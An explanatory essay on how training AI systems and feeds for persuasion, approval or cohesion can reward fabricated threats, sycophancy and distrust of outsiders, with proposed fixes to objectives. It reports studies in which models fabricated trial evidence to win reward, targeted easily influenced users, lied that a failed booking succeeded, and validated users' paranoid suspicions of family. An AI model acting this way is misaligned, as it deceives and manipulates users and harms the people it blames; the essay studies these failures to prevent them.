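The smaller model fabricated something in 73% of trials after training against a juror who started out undecided, and in nearly all trials after training against a skeptical one. Skepticism therefore didn't protect the juror from fabrication, and may have made it more worthwhile. In the newsletter model, skeptical readers are a safeguard because they are more likely to catch a false claim, but readers who are harder to convince don't provide that safeguard if they can't check the evidence.

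The same model played the juror and, separately, compared the prosecutor's claims with the evidence. It could identify many of the fabrications when asked to look for them, but the reward depended only on what the juror believed. When the researchers subtracted points for fabrication and other manipulative tactics, the models used fewer than half as many of these tactics but became less persuasive. Merely describing the forbidden tactics in the instructions had little lasting effect. The models identified the forbidden tactics in their reasoning but continued to use them.

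Fabrication was associated with larger changes in the simulated juror's belief, which seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' findings. This may be because people in Britain know something about British politics, whereas a simulated juror knows little about a particular trial from 1804. If so, false claims should be most persuasive on subjects the audience knows least about, as in Glaeser's model of hatred. But the two studies also differ in their models, training and definitions of a false claim, so this explanation needs to be tested separately.

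Wei and colleagues counted fabrications of every kind. Their list of manipulative tactics includes "threats", but as a way of coercing the listener, not as claims about danger from outside. In one of their examples, the fabrication makes a danger seem smaller. Francis Smith stood trial for killing Thomas Millwood in Hammersmith, where rumors of a ghost had frightened people for weeks, and a relative had warned Millwood about his white clothes. The model falsely claimed that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night, which would presumably help a prosecutor by making Smith's fear look less reasonable. The model had learned to invent whatever helped to convict, which in this case meant denying a threat.

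### Counting threats

El and Zou, Hackenburg and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues all measured falsehood or rhetoric, but none counted claims about external threats. El and Zou's experiment would be easy to adapt because they released their simulations, and all the experiments took only about 75 hours on a single graphics processor. A checker could list every danger that a message attributes to an outside group and look for it in the source text. A danger missing from the source may be invented, and one that the message describes as larger than the source does may be exaggerated. A human would then have to check whether the claim was true despite differing from the source.

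If 2% of an untrained model's messages contained an invented threat and training doubled that to 4%, researchers would need about 1,100 messages from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. That is only slightly more than El and Zou used. Researchers should also train several copies of each model, because a single copy could develop a pattern by chance. Rewarding some copies for votes and others for how united the audience feels would show whether a cohesion score encourages invented threats more than a popularity score does.

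## Chatbots and users' distrust of other people

A group can be as small as one user and one chatbot, which makes everyone else an outsider, including the user's family and friends. If the chatbot made these people look hostile, the user might confide in it more and in them less. The user also scores the chatbot by tapping a thumbs-up or by coming back. El and Zou's models had to please twenty simulated voters with one speech, but a chatbot can tailor each reply to one person.

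### From approval to agreement

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of the chatbots' replies. If people prefer replies that agree with them, training makes the chatbot more likely to agree with users, even when they are wrong. This tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister hasn't answered two messages and must be shutting her out. The chatbot could reply that the sister may be busy, or that the woman is right and deserves better. If users in this situation give the second reply more thumbs-ups, training on those ratings will favor it, and the sister doesn't get to rate the replies. But if the woman had written fondly about her sister, the same training would favor praise for the sister. Training on users' approval rewards agreement, so it encourages distrust mainly in users who already feel some.

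OpenAI ran into this problem with a GPT-4o update that it released on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and also pleased them by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* indicates that the model was part of a service with 500 million weekly users.

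The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small change in the weights of the signals can be enough to make training encourage sycophancy. Suppose a sycophantic reply loses 2 points on the main signal and gains 3 on user ratings. If ratings count half as much as the main signal, the reply loses half a point overall and training discourages it, but if they count three quarters as much, it gains a quarter of a point and training encourages it.

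None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs data, so those data are a likely but unproven cause.

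### Singling out the most easily influenced users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model is rewarded only for user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models simulated the users and rated the conversations, and training made highly rated behavior more likely. In one therapy-like setting, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or using violence, and approved of encouragement. The model was encouraging them within a few rounds of training.

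Most real users would probably rate such encouragement badly, so Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users easy to influence. The other 98% rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2% and still advised everyone else properly.

A chatbot can get the highest average approval by flattering only the users who are easily influenced. Suppose these users make up 2% of the total and approve of 30% of honest replies and 90% of flattering ones, while other users approve of 80% and 50%. Average approval is then 79.0% if the chatbot is honest with everyone, 50.8% if it flatters everyone, and 80.2% if it flatters only the easily influenced users. A company that tracked average approval would see a rise of about one point over honesty and might welcome it.

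The harm was also hard to detect. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because the test questions didn't resemble those users' messages. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful replies. To find the harm, an auditor would have to test the chatbot with users who seem lonely, suspicious or dependent on it.

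In another setting, the model learned something close to raising a false alarm. It had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users disliked hearing about the failure, so it learned to lie that the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues filtered out conversations that another model judged harmful, the lying stopped, but the model more often discouraged users from booking. In one example, it asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York "with this weather", using a danger outside the conversation to avoid a bad rating. They counted attempts to discourage a booking, but not how many of these mentioned a danger.

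The experiments had no real users, and none of their settings specifically rewarded the model for turning someone against other people. The researchers also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but this was too unstable to produce more harm than training over one or two steps. The experiments therefore can't show whether a chatbot would create distrust now to make the user more dependent later.

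In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found no sign that models single out lonely users when selling something. They gave 15 models a hidden goal, such as getting an airline customer to accept a voucher instead of a larger refund, and 12 used a customer's distress or money troubles to push it. But in the nine open models, customers who said they had nobody to talk to faced no more of this pressure than customers with family and friends. These models were following a business's instructions, though, and a model trained to prolong conversations might treat lonely people differently.

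### What happens in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in real use. The two lead researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The team used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. They rated a conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or gave fabricated information. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) received this rating. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases.

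Problems were more common when people talked about their personal lives. Sharma and colleagues also looked for conversations in which users left moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. Counting moderate and severe cases of all three problems, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software development.

In one group of severe cases, Claude confirmed users' claims that people were stalking or conspiring against them, with phrases such as "SMOKING GUN" and "100% certain". The supposed conspirators included family members, colleagues and intelligence services. Much of the evidence was mundane, such as a technical glitch or something on social media. Users asked "am I crazy?" and took each confirmation as further proof. In other conversations, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave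 them.

Some users acted on their new beliefs by ending relationships or confronting the people they suspected, and most of them expressed no regret. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. They consider this a minimum because they couldn't track users across conversations.

They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and to those in which the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. But ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret. Users can therefore give a thumbs-down to a mistake they have noticed, but someone who still believes a false accusation has no reason to complain. In the newsletter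 model, p is close to zero for such an accusation, at least until the rating has been used in training.

The higher ratings don't prove that people prefer distortion to honesty, because users who come for emotional support may rate any reply generously, and nobody showed the same user an honest alternative. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people prefer and can supply the reward during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 replies barely changed the share of problematic ones. Training on that model's scores would probably do less harm than training directly on thumbs-ups, but it wouldn't remove the problem.

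### Confirming an enemy or inventing one

Sharma and colleagues found that distortion came mostly from Claude validating what users already believed, followed by false precision, meaning specific claims about things nobody could know. Outright fabrication was rare. The distortions were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling.

This is evidence against the idea that chatbots commonly make up enemies for their users. The user usually brings the suspicion, and the chatbot makes it look better supported than it is. If the woman's sister is annoyed, calling her silence a deliberate punishment exaggerates a real problem. False claims about the sister's state of mind are also hard to expose, because neither the woman nor the chatbot can observe it.

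A user can come to believe in an enemy who doesn't exist even if the chatbot never suggests one. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that her sister is reading her email. She asks the chatbot about four odd events, and each time it agrees that they point to her sister. If she treats each answer as doubling the odds, they rise to 16 to 9, or 64%. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not her sister was reading the email, its answers aren't evidence, and she should still think the chance is 10%.

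The study may also have undercounted fabrication. The researchers sorted 7,200 moderate and severe cases into 132 groups of about 55 conversations each, and a language model coded a summary of each group. A summary might have omitted a lie that appeared in only one or two of the group's conversations.

The difference from Wei and colleagues' prosecutor, which fabricated evidence in most trials after training, may be due to the task. The prosecutor had to change the mind of a juror who knew only what it presented, while a chatbot can get a suspicious user's approval by agreeing. If so, a system is more likely to invent a threat when it has to persuade someone, and to validate one that the person already believes in.

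Some suspicions are correct. Sharma and colleagues found users who described domestic violence or other abuse, and a chatbot that defended every partner would endanger them. A model reading the conversation gets only one side of the story, so it can judge how confident a reply is more reliably than whether an accusation is true.

### The lawsuits of November 2025

On November 6, 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide (Ortutay, 2025, *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help*). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and harmful delusions, and that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings.

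The lawyers' petition to have the courts handle the cases together alleges that ChatGPT drew users away from other people, and that OpenAI designed it to create psychological dependency through sycophancy, a memory for intimate details and constant availability "capable of supplanting human relationships". The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) cautions that the petition is a partisan presentation. A chatbot could also take a family's place just by answering at three in the morning, without saying anything bad about them. That isolation would be harmful, but it wouldn't involve an external threat.

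In August 2025, a former tech worker named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, one suit alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. A federal ruling in April 2026 let that suit continue without deciding whether the allegation is true. Even if the allegation is true, ChatGPT confirmed a suspicion that Soelberg already had. Chat records could establish that it did so, but they would be weaker evidence that he wouldn't have killed her without that confirmation.

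San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026) granted the petition in February 2026 and brought the seven suits together with five others. OpenAI had supported this step. By December 1, there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and therefore not subject to the stricter rules for defective products, while the families argue that its design makes it a defective product. Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against the company in October, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

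OpenAI has acknowledged that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was sycophantic and that it trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings. This doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused any of the deaths or delusions. The update was also available for only a few days, while the lawsuits concern GPT-4o more broadly, which OpenAI had launched a year earlier.

### Was engagement the objective?

Matthew Bergman, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, said in a statement that Ortutay quotes that the design of ChatGPT blurred the line between tool and companion to increase "user engagement and market share". That is a claim about the company's motives. OpenAI's published account doesn't show that training rewarded engagement, in the sense of longer conversations or more return visits. The company lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things it considers when choosing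 rewards. It mentions usage patterns only as one of the measures it checks when it tries a new version on a small number of users.

Training a chatbot for approval can reward different replies than training it for engagement. Suppose a user says she is going to call her mother. She would probably approve if the chatbot encouraged her, but the call would end the conversation. Training only on approval gives a model little incentive to discourage the call, while training on time spent does. Chat records in which ChatGPT repeatedly talked users out of contact they wanted would therefore suggest something beyond ordinary sycophancy. Records in which it agreed with complaints about a mother would be consistent with either objective.

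Engagement could also have shaped ChatGPT without being used as a training reward. If a company tests several versions and releases the one that people use most, it is selecting for engagement. Krueger and colleagues found in experiments that this kind of selection can favor behavior that each program's own reward does not favor. The effect would probably be weaker than that of direct training, because the number of versions a company compares is far smaller than the number of replies compared in training. OpenAI says it released the April update because of "positive signals" from the users who tried it, but it doesn't say how much those signals were based on usage. Its launch records could show this, and its training records would show whether any reward depended on how long people stayed.

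## Ranking designed to bring divided groups together

Critics of engagement ranking often propose replacing it with bridging-based ranking, which favors content that appeals to people who usually disagree. *Bridging-Based Ranking*, a policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center, argues that platforms should make it the default. Bridging-based ranking would probably demote most of the partisan hostility that engagement ranking promotes, because few Democrats approve of attacks on Democrats. But like the newsletter assistant, it optimizes for something close to cohesion, so it could promote posts about an enemy that both sides share.

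### How Community Notes finds agreement

The best-known example is X's Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta adopted the same model in January 2025, when it dropped its American fact-checking partners, according to CJR's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* (2025).

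Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method as Twitter first used it. A program counts each "helpful" rating as 1 and each "not helpful" rating as 0, and predicts every rating as

overall average + rater's leniency + note's own score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The program starts with no information about anyone's politics. It adjusts all these numbers until its predictions fit the ratings as closely as possible. If two people keep disagreeing about the same notes, the numbers for their viewpoints end up with opposite signs.

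Suppose the overall average is 0.2, and two raters of ordinary leniency (0) have viewpoints of 0.5 and −0.5. A partisan note has a viewpoint of 0.6, and its own score is 0.3. The program predicts that the first rater will give it 0.8 and the second 0.2. For a more neutral note, with a viewpoint of 0.1 and its own score of 0.45, it predicts 0.7 and 0.6. Twitter showed notes whose own score was at least 0.40, so it would show only the more neutral note, even if most raters shared the first rater's politics and preferred the partisan one.

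The program also penalizes large numbers, and the penalty on a note's own score is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoints. It therefore attributes as much of the approval as it can to viewpoints, and the rest to the note.

This ranking seems to select informative notes. In a survey in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen this way were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. Notes that had simply won 84% of the votes reduced agreement by 22%. On Twitter, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the post.

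One likely reason is that partisans catch each other's errors. But Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that large groups may rate a misleading note as helpful because it fits what they already believe. The viewpoint term corrects for this only if enough other raters believe the opposite.

### Two camps and an absent enemy

Ordinary posts leave more room for attacking outsiders than notes do, because a note has to add context to someone else's post. *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (Axios, 2025) reports that in June 2025, X was testing a way to find posts liked by people with differing opinions. According to Social Media Today, X said the ratings wouldn't affect a post's reach during the test but might later help "spotlight" such posts.

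Suppose a town's website ranks posts this way. Of its 100 raters, 80 are on the left and 20 on the right. One post calls people on the right crooks, and another proposes a plan to repair the roads. A third blames seasonal farm workers for a series of burglaries, although the police have no evidence against them. None of the workers uses the site.

| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Approval among all raters | Bridging score |
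|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the right | 90% | 10% | 74% | 50% |
| Road plan | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Blaming the farm workers | 70% | 80% | 72% | 75% |

The bridging score here is a simplified version of a note's own score that leaves out leniency and the penalties. It predicts how someone halfway between the two camps would respond, so it equals the average of the two camps' approval rates, regardless of each camp's size.

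In a simple vote, the post attacking the right comes first because the left has more raters. Bridging moves that post to last place, as its designers would want, but also moves the false accusation from second place to first. Scoring each post by its approval in the camp that likes it less doesn't help, since the accusation still ranks first with 70%, against 60% for the road plan and 10% for the attack.

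The result might change if the farm workers joined the site. If they all rejected the accusation, liked the road plan as much as everyone else does, and were placed midway between the camps by the program, the accusation's score would fall to about 64% with workers making up 10% of raters, but it would still rank first. The road plan would overtake it only when workers made up about 14% of raters.

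Under Twitter's original rules, before calculating final scores, the program dropped raters whose judgments had matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time. Twitter did this to keep very poor raters from influencing the outcome. But suppose a farm worker agreed with six of ten results and rejected the other four, which were accusations that both camps had found helpful. That worker would match only 60% of the time and would also be dropped.

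The example depends on both camps distrusting the same people, which may be uncommon in a divided country. If the left had defended the workers, the accusation would have scored about as badly as the attack on the right. Bridging therefore screens out enemies that only one side believes in. Jahani and colleagues' experiment suggests that even a foreign enemy may fail to unite the camps.

### A prejudice that both sides share

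In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) set out a research program for bridging, with the goal of increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides. They concede that this goal may be "too neutral". They write that some people on the left and right probably share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, and that a system could bring the two sides together around it. They suggest that designers may have to restrict which kinds of bridging a system promotes. They also ask what "bridging-bait" would look like, meaning content that exploits a bridging score the way clickbait exploits click counts.

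They raise the shared prejudice as a possibility but give no case of a system promoting one. They also raise the more familiar worry that bridging will fill feeds with cat videos. Such feeds would be dull, but they would also protect the farm workers. A cat video that 90% of both camps like would rank well above the accusation, and creators looking for approval would have little reason to write about burglars. If a platform limits bridging to political and social posts to exclude cat videos, it also removes the posts most likely to outrank the accusation.

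Ovadya and Thorburn add that bridging some divides may make others worse, and that formal measures may be unable to balance the two effects. In the town, left and right might come to trust each other more while both became more hostile to the workers. This would look like a success in a survey that covered only residents' views of the opposing camp.

### Selling cohesion to communities

In *Prosocial Media* (2025), Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues propose a platform that earns money from cohesion. Existing platforms use information about people's social ties to choose content, and the researchers argue that maximizing engagement damages those ties. The proposed platform would aim to strengthen social ties as well as use information about them.

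The platform would identify communities from declared membership or from clusters of shared attitudes. It would then look for divisions inside each community and favor posts that win agreement across those divisions or represent the different sides fairly. Labels would show readers which communities a post brings together. Communities and individuals could pay to see more of the content they value, and the platform would reward people who create it.

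The design draws on Simmel's idea that each person belongs to many overlapping groups. This overlap gives people some protection from being cast as a shared enemy. If farm workers sing in the church choir, an accusation against them divides the choir, so the ranking gives it less credit there. Workers who share no community with the residents don't have this protection.

The labels could increase the danger to people cast as a shared enemy. Weyl and colleagues argue that a belief helps people act together only when they know that others hold it too, which is one reason they want labels. But if a label showed that left and right both accept the accusation, a resident who wants to drive the workers out would also learn that the neighbors might help.

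In their section on limitations, they call the design speculative and untested. They also warn that groups can use social capital, the ties that help people coordinate, for bad ends. They cite research finding that the Nazi party tended to consolidate faster in regions of Weimar Germany with more social capital. This warning concerns what a cohesive society may go on to do. The section leaves out the possibility that hostility to outsiders might produce the cohesion, in which case the platform would be charging for hostility. They do recommend continuously evaluating how the platform affects different communities, which could reveal harm to the farm workers if the evaluators count them as a community.

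### Bridging in real feeds

In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues applied bridging to a dataset of 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. A simple version ranked links from higher-quality sites higher, but it could also push down links about controversial topics. The researchers suggest that platforms take the topic into account if they want to keep such subjects visible.

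This side effect could make a shared enemy harder to challenge. Suppose someone in the town posts a defense of the farm workers, and 60% of the left but only 20% of the right approve. It scores 40%, compared with the accusation's 75%, so only the defense counts as controversial. Ranking each topic separately would keep burglary in the feed, but the accusation would still rank above the defense.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month experiment on three platforms, tested several forms of bridging on real users. The feed closest to the town's ranking, Diverse Approval, replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model scored as likely to be valuable to both an average Republican and an average Democrat. On its own, this feed had no significant effect on affective polarization, and its users spent less time on X. Stray and colleagues hadn't systematically checked the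 language model's scores. They also drew the new posts from a chosen list of sources, mostly relatively neutral news outlets, civil society organizations and politicians. This presumably kept out most posts about invented enemies, a safeguard that an open platform wouldn't have.

Two other feeds ranked posts and comments by how they were written. One promoted qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and had no significant effect on polarization. The other also demoted insults, attacks on people's identity, moral outrage and scapegoating, and it reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations. The difference between the two feeds could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that demoting this content caused the reduction.

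Across all five experimental feeds, people grew warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own. That doesn't look like the common-enemy effect, which should strengthen people's attachment to their own side or at least leave it intact. General trust in people also rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. But the warmth questions covered only Democrats and Republicans, so they couldn't show whether users had become more hostile to anyone else.

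### A model that writes for endorsement

A language model, unlike a feed, could write the accusation itself. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that writes statements for a group to agree on. Its developers, most of them at Google DeepMind, called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

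Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts 16 possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system then holds a simulated election with these rankings and shows the group the winner. Members write criticisms of the winner, which the system uses to produce a revised statement.

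Participants chose the machine's statement over a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators could earn a bonus for each statement their group preferred. Groups were also less divided after using the machine. The revised statements gave dissenting members more weight than their share of the group, so the machine didn't get these results by ignoring minorities.

But the machine had no means of checking facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed or harmful opinions could lead to a statement with the same faults. If all five members of a group blame the farm workers, a statement blaming them will probably win. The machine would then be repeating an accusation, not inventing one. If a statement contained an accusation that no member had made, members could object to it in their criticisms, though they might also welcome it.

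How the system counts votes matters if one of the five members is a farm worker. If the other four rank the accusation first, it wins the simulated election. An earlier version of the system tried a rule that considers only the most dissatisfied member. That rule would reject the accusation. Neither rule helps a worker who isn't in the group. Tessler, Evans and colleagues write in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that designers should consider the costs to people who aren't part of the deliberation.

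Some critics object to making agreement the target at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that Habermas didn't want deliberation designed to end in consensus. Habermas also held that deliberation should exclude nobody with something relevant to contribute. Five residents who agree about the farm workers without hearing from one would not meet that standard, but the machine would score their statement as highly as if they had.

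One result suggests that a system built to win endorsement needn't turn people against outsiders. In a virtual citizens' assembly whose participants were chosen to represent the British population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51% after deliberation, though few participants can have been asylum seekers themselves. There was weaker evidence that support for encouraging national pride also rose, from 42% to 57%. However, the researchers had screened the questions to avoid provoking offensive comments, which probably removed the subjects most likely to lead a group to agree on an enemy.

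### Looking for the failure

None of these studies reports a deployed bridging system that promoted a shared enemy, but none was designed to look for one, so this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

Community Notes would be a good system to study because Twitter designed it to publish its ratings. Researchers could check whether notes shown to the public blamed an unpopular group without support from their sources, and look for accurate notes that were never shown. Suppose a post falsely accuses a small religious group of poisoning a well, and most people on both sides distrust that group. A note correcting the post would need approval from some of the people who believe the accusation, and might not get it.

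That second failure seems more likely than the first, since the system would only have to leave a false claim uncorrected. To test for it, researchers could collect accurate corrections of two kinds of false claims: those about either party and those about groups that both parties dislike. If 10% of the corrections about parties reached the public but only 5% of those about disliked groups did, researchers would need about 430 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

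## Choosing objectives for persuasive AI

Bridging changes whose approval counts, but an accusation's score still doesn't depend on whether it is true. A system learns to raise false alarms only if alarm raises its score, it can cause alarm, training reinforces that behavior, and falsehood and harm to outsiders lower its score too little. The table lists changes developers can make to other parts of an objective, each targeting one of these conditions.

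| Change to the objective | Condition it targets | Main cost | How alarm could still pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalize inaccurate claims about danger | Falsehood costs too little | Checking claims, and some persuasiveness | True but one-sided stories |
| Rank by values that users choose | Alarm raises the score | Effort from users | Frightening posts that express a chosen value |
| Score late enough for exposure | Falsehood costs too little | Slow training | Dangers that never come due |
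| Count harm to outsiders | Harm to outsiders costs too little | Surveys beyond the audience | Enemies nobody thought to survey |
| Ignore gains that run through changed beliefs | Training credits the system for alarm | Fewer clicks, and a model of users' beliefs | Users who are already alarmed |

A developer could also make a system unable to cause alarm, but then it couldn't warn anyone either.

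### Requiring accurate claims

The simplest accuracy rule lowers a system's score for every claim about danger that the evidence doesn't support. Banning outright invention may barely reduce persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, its conversations moved opinions 0.7 points less than without that instruction, a difference that could be due to chance. But they estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings, which also produced many more inaccurate claims, would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. A company that gave up those settings could lose as much as 6.5 points of persuasive effect.

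Wei and colleagues rewarded their simulated prosecutors mainly for how much the juror's belief changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and tried subtracting 0.3 for each kind of forbidden tactic a model used in a trial. Most of the improvement came from a drop in coercive tactics, such as urging the juror to update their belief. False and distorted claims were harder to remove, possibly because the penalty counted each kind of tactic only once per trial. After one fabrication, a model could add five more without increasing the penalty. A developer could avoid this by penalizing each false claim separately.

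Good examples reduced the trade-off. Before the penalized training, some models learned to imitate 614 trials in which another model, GPT-5.4-mini, had used no forbidden tactics. These models ended up using 60–72% fewer forbidden tactics, while their effect on the juror still grew by 31% for the smaller model and 49% for the larger one. Without the examples, it grew by about a quarter for both.

Teaching models to recognize fabrications didn't work nearly as well. They learned to do this almost perfectly but used about as many forbidden tactics as before, presumably because fabricating still carried no penalty.

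An accuracy rule also can't catch a feed that shows someone forty true burglary stories, which can exaggerate the risk of burglary. Grüning and Kamin (2025), in *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety*, cite evidence that when some stories carry a fact-checking label, readers may assume that the unlabeled ones are true. A platform that checks only its most popular warnings could therefore make the rest more believable.

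### Ranking by values that users choose

Ranking by what users say they want removes the reward for angry replies. Milli and colleagues did this by asking users about individual tweets. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) starts from 19 general values, such as caring, tradition and safety in the wider society. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each value. The user weights each value from −1 to 1, and a post's total is the weighted sum of its scores.

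Suppose a user gives societal security a weight of 1 and caring a weight of 0.5. A post thanking the fire brigade scores 3 for security and 4 for caring, for a weighted total of 5. A post about an invented invasion scores 6 for security and 0 for caring, so it ranks first with 6. If the user sets security to 0, the thank-you post ranks first, 2 to 0. The method measures which values a post expresses without checking whether the post is true, so it removes the advantage of alarming posts only for users who don't ask for security. People who write posts could also learn to present any accusation as concern for public safety.

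*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* tested in two experiments whether people could recognize feeds ranked by their own values. In the first, 141 people tried to pick the feed ranked by a value they held from pairs made with posts in their own X timelines. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. According to the paper's project page, they picked the right feed 72.6% of the time after changing one value, but 61.5% of the time after changing several. If people have trouble recognizing the feed they set up, they may not notice that one of their sliders is bringing in frightening posts.

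The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.06 with X's, where 1 would mean identical orders. But Jahanbakhsh and colleagues only re-ranked posts that X's algorithm had already selected, so engagement still determined which posts were available. Even if people recognize a feed as their own, it may not be less alarming.

### Waiting for false alarms to come out

In the newsletter model, an honest issue earns 3 points, an exaggerated one earns 6, and getting caught exaggerating subtracts 10. Suppose readers have caught 10% of exaggerations after a week, 30% after a month and 60% after six months. An exaggerated issue averages 5 points when scored after a week, 3 after a month and 0 after six months. Honest issues therefore score higher if the developer waits more than a month to score them.

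Asking staff every six months how united they feel would combine the effects of 26 issues into one answer. It would be better to record each issue's rating promptly, keep a list of its claims, and deduct points when one proves false, so that the deduction applies to the message that earned the points. The developer also wouldn't have to rely on readers to punish false alarms, and Lim and colleagues' tornado surveys suggest that readers may not do so.

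A system could respond by choosing dangers that aren't expected to occur by any particular time. If readers catch only 5% of claims that a rival "may be planning something", those claims average 5.5 points however long the developer waits. One remedy is to give no credit for a warning until a date by which some evidence should have appeared.

That remedy would wrongly penalize accurate warnings about rare events. If a town has a 1% chance of flooding each year, a dry year doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Developers can judge such forecasts only by checking many of them together. Out of 100 separate warnings of a 40% risk, about 40 should come true, and if only 15 do, the system has been overstating the danger.

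### Counting people outside the audience

An objective can include a message's effects on the people it blames as well as on its readers. The developer could ask the people blamed how others have treated them, or ask readers how willing they are to hire those people or live next to them.

How the developer adds up the answers can change what the system publishes. Suppose an accusation makes 1,000 residents feel 0.2 points more united and leaves 20 farm workers 4 points worse off. The residents gain 200 points in total and the workers lose 80, so a system that maximizes the sum will publish the accusation. If the developer instead averages within each group and adds the two averages, the result is a loss of 3.8 points, and the system won't publish it. Averaging protects small groups, but it also gives each worker 50 times the weight of a resident, which some residents may consider unfair.

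Someone also has to decide which groups the penalty covers. A system that loses points for blaming farm workers may learn to blame a group that isn't on the list. It could also exaggerate the danger of a flood without losing points, because that blames no one. A penalty on all harm to outsiders would discourage some accurate reporting. If a factory is poisoning the river, for example, a story about it will harm the factory's owners.

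### Cutting the path through beliefs

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what state it should be in and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their method removes the system's incentive to change beliefs at all, rather than rewarding it for producing the right ones.

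In a feed, posts can affect clicks directly or by changing how threatened the user feels:

```
choice of posts ----------------------> clicks
       |                                  ^
       +----X---> perceived threat -------+
```

Training ignores the arrow marked X. It rewards the system for the clicks its posts would have received if perceived threat had been at the level produced by a harmless default, such as showing ordinary posts.

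In the earlier two-post example, two alarming posts get 0.40 clicks because the first makes the user much more likely to click the second. Training now scores the second post as if the user were still calm and had a 0.10 probability of clicking it, so the pair scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. Two ordinary posts score 0.24, so the system shows those instead. The platform gets 40% fewer clicks than it would have from the alarming posts.

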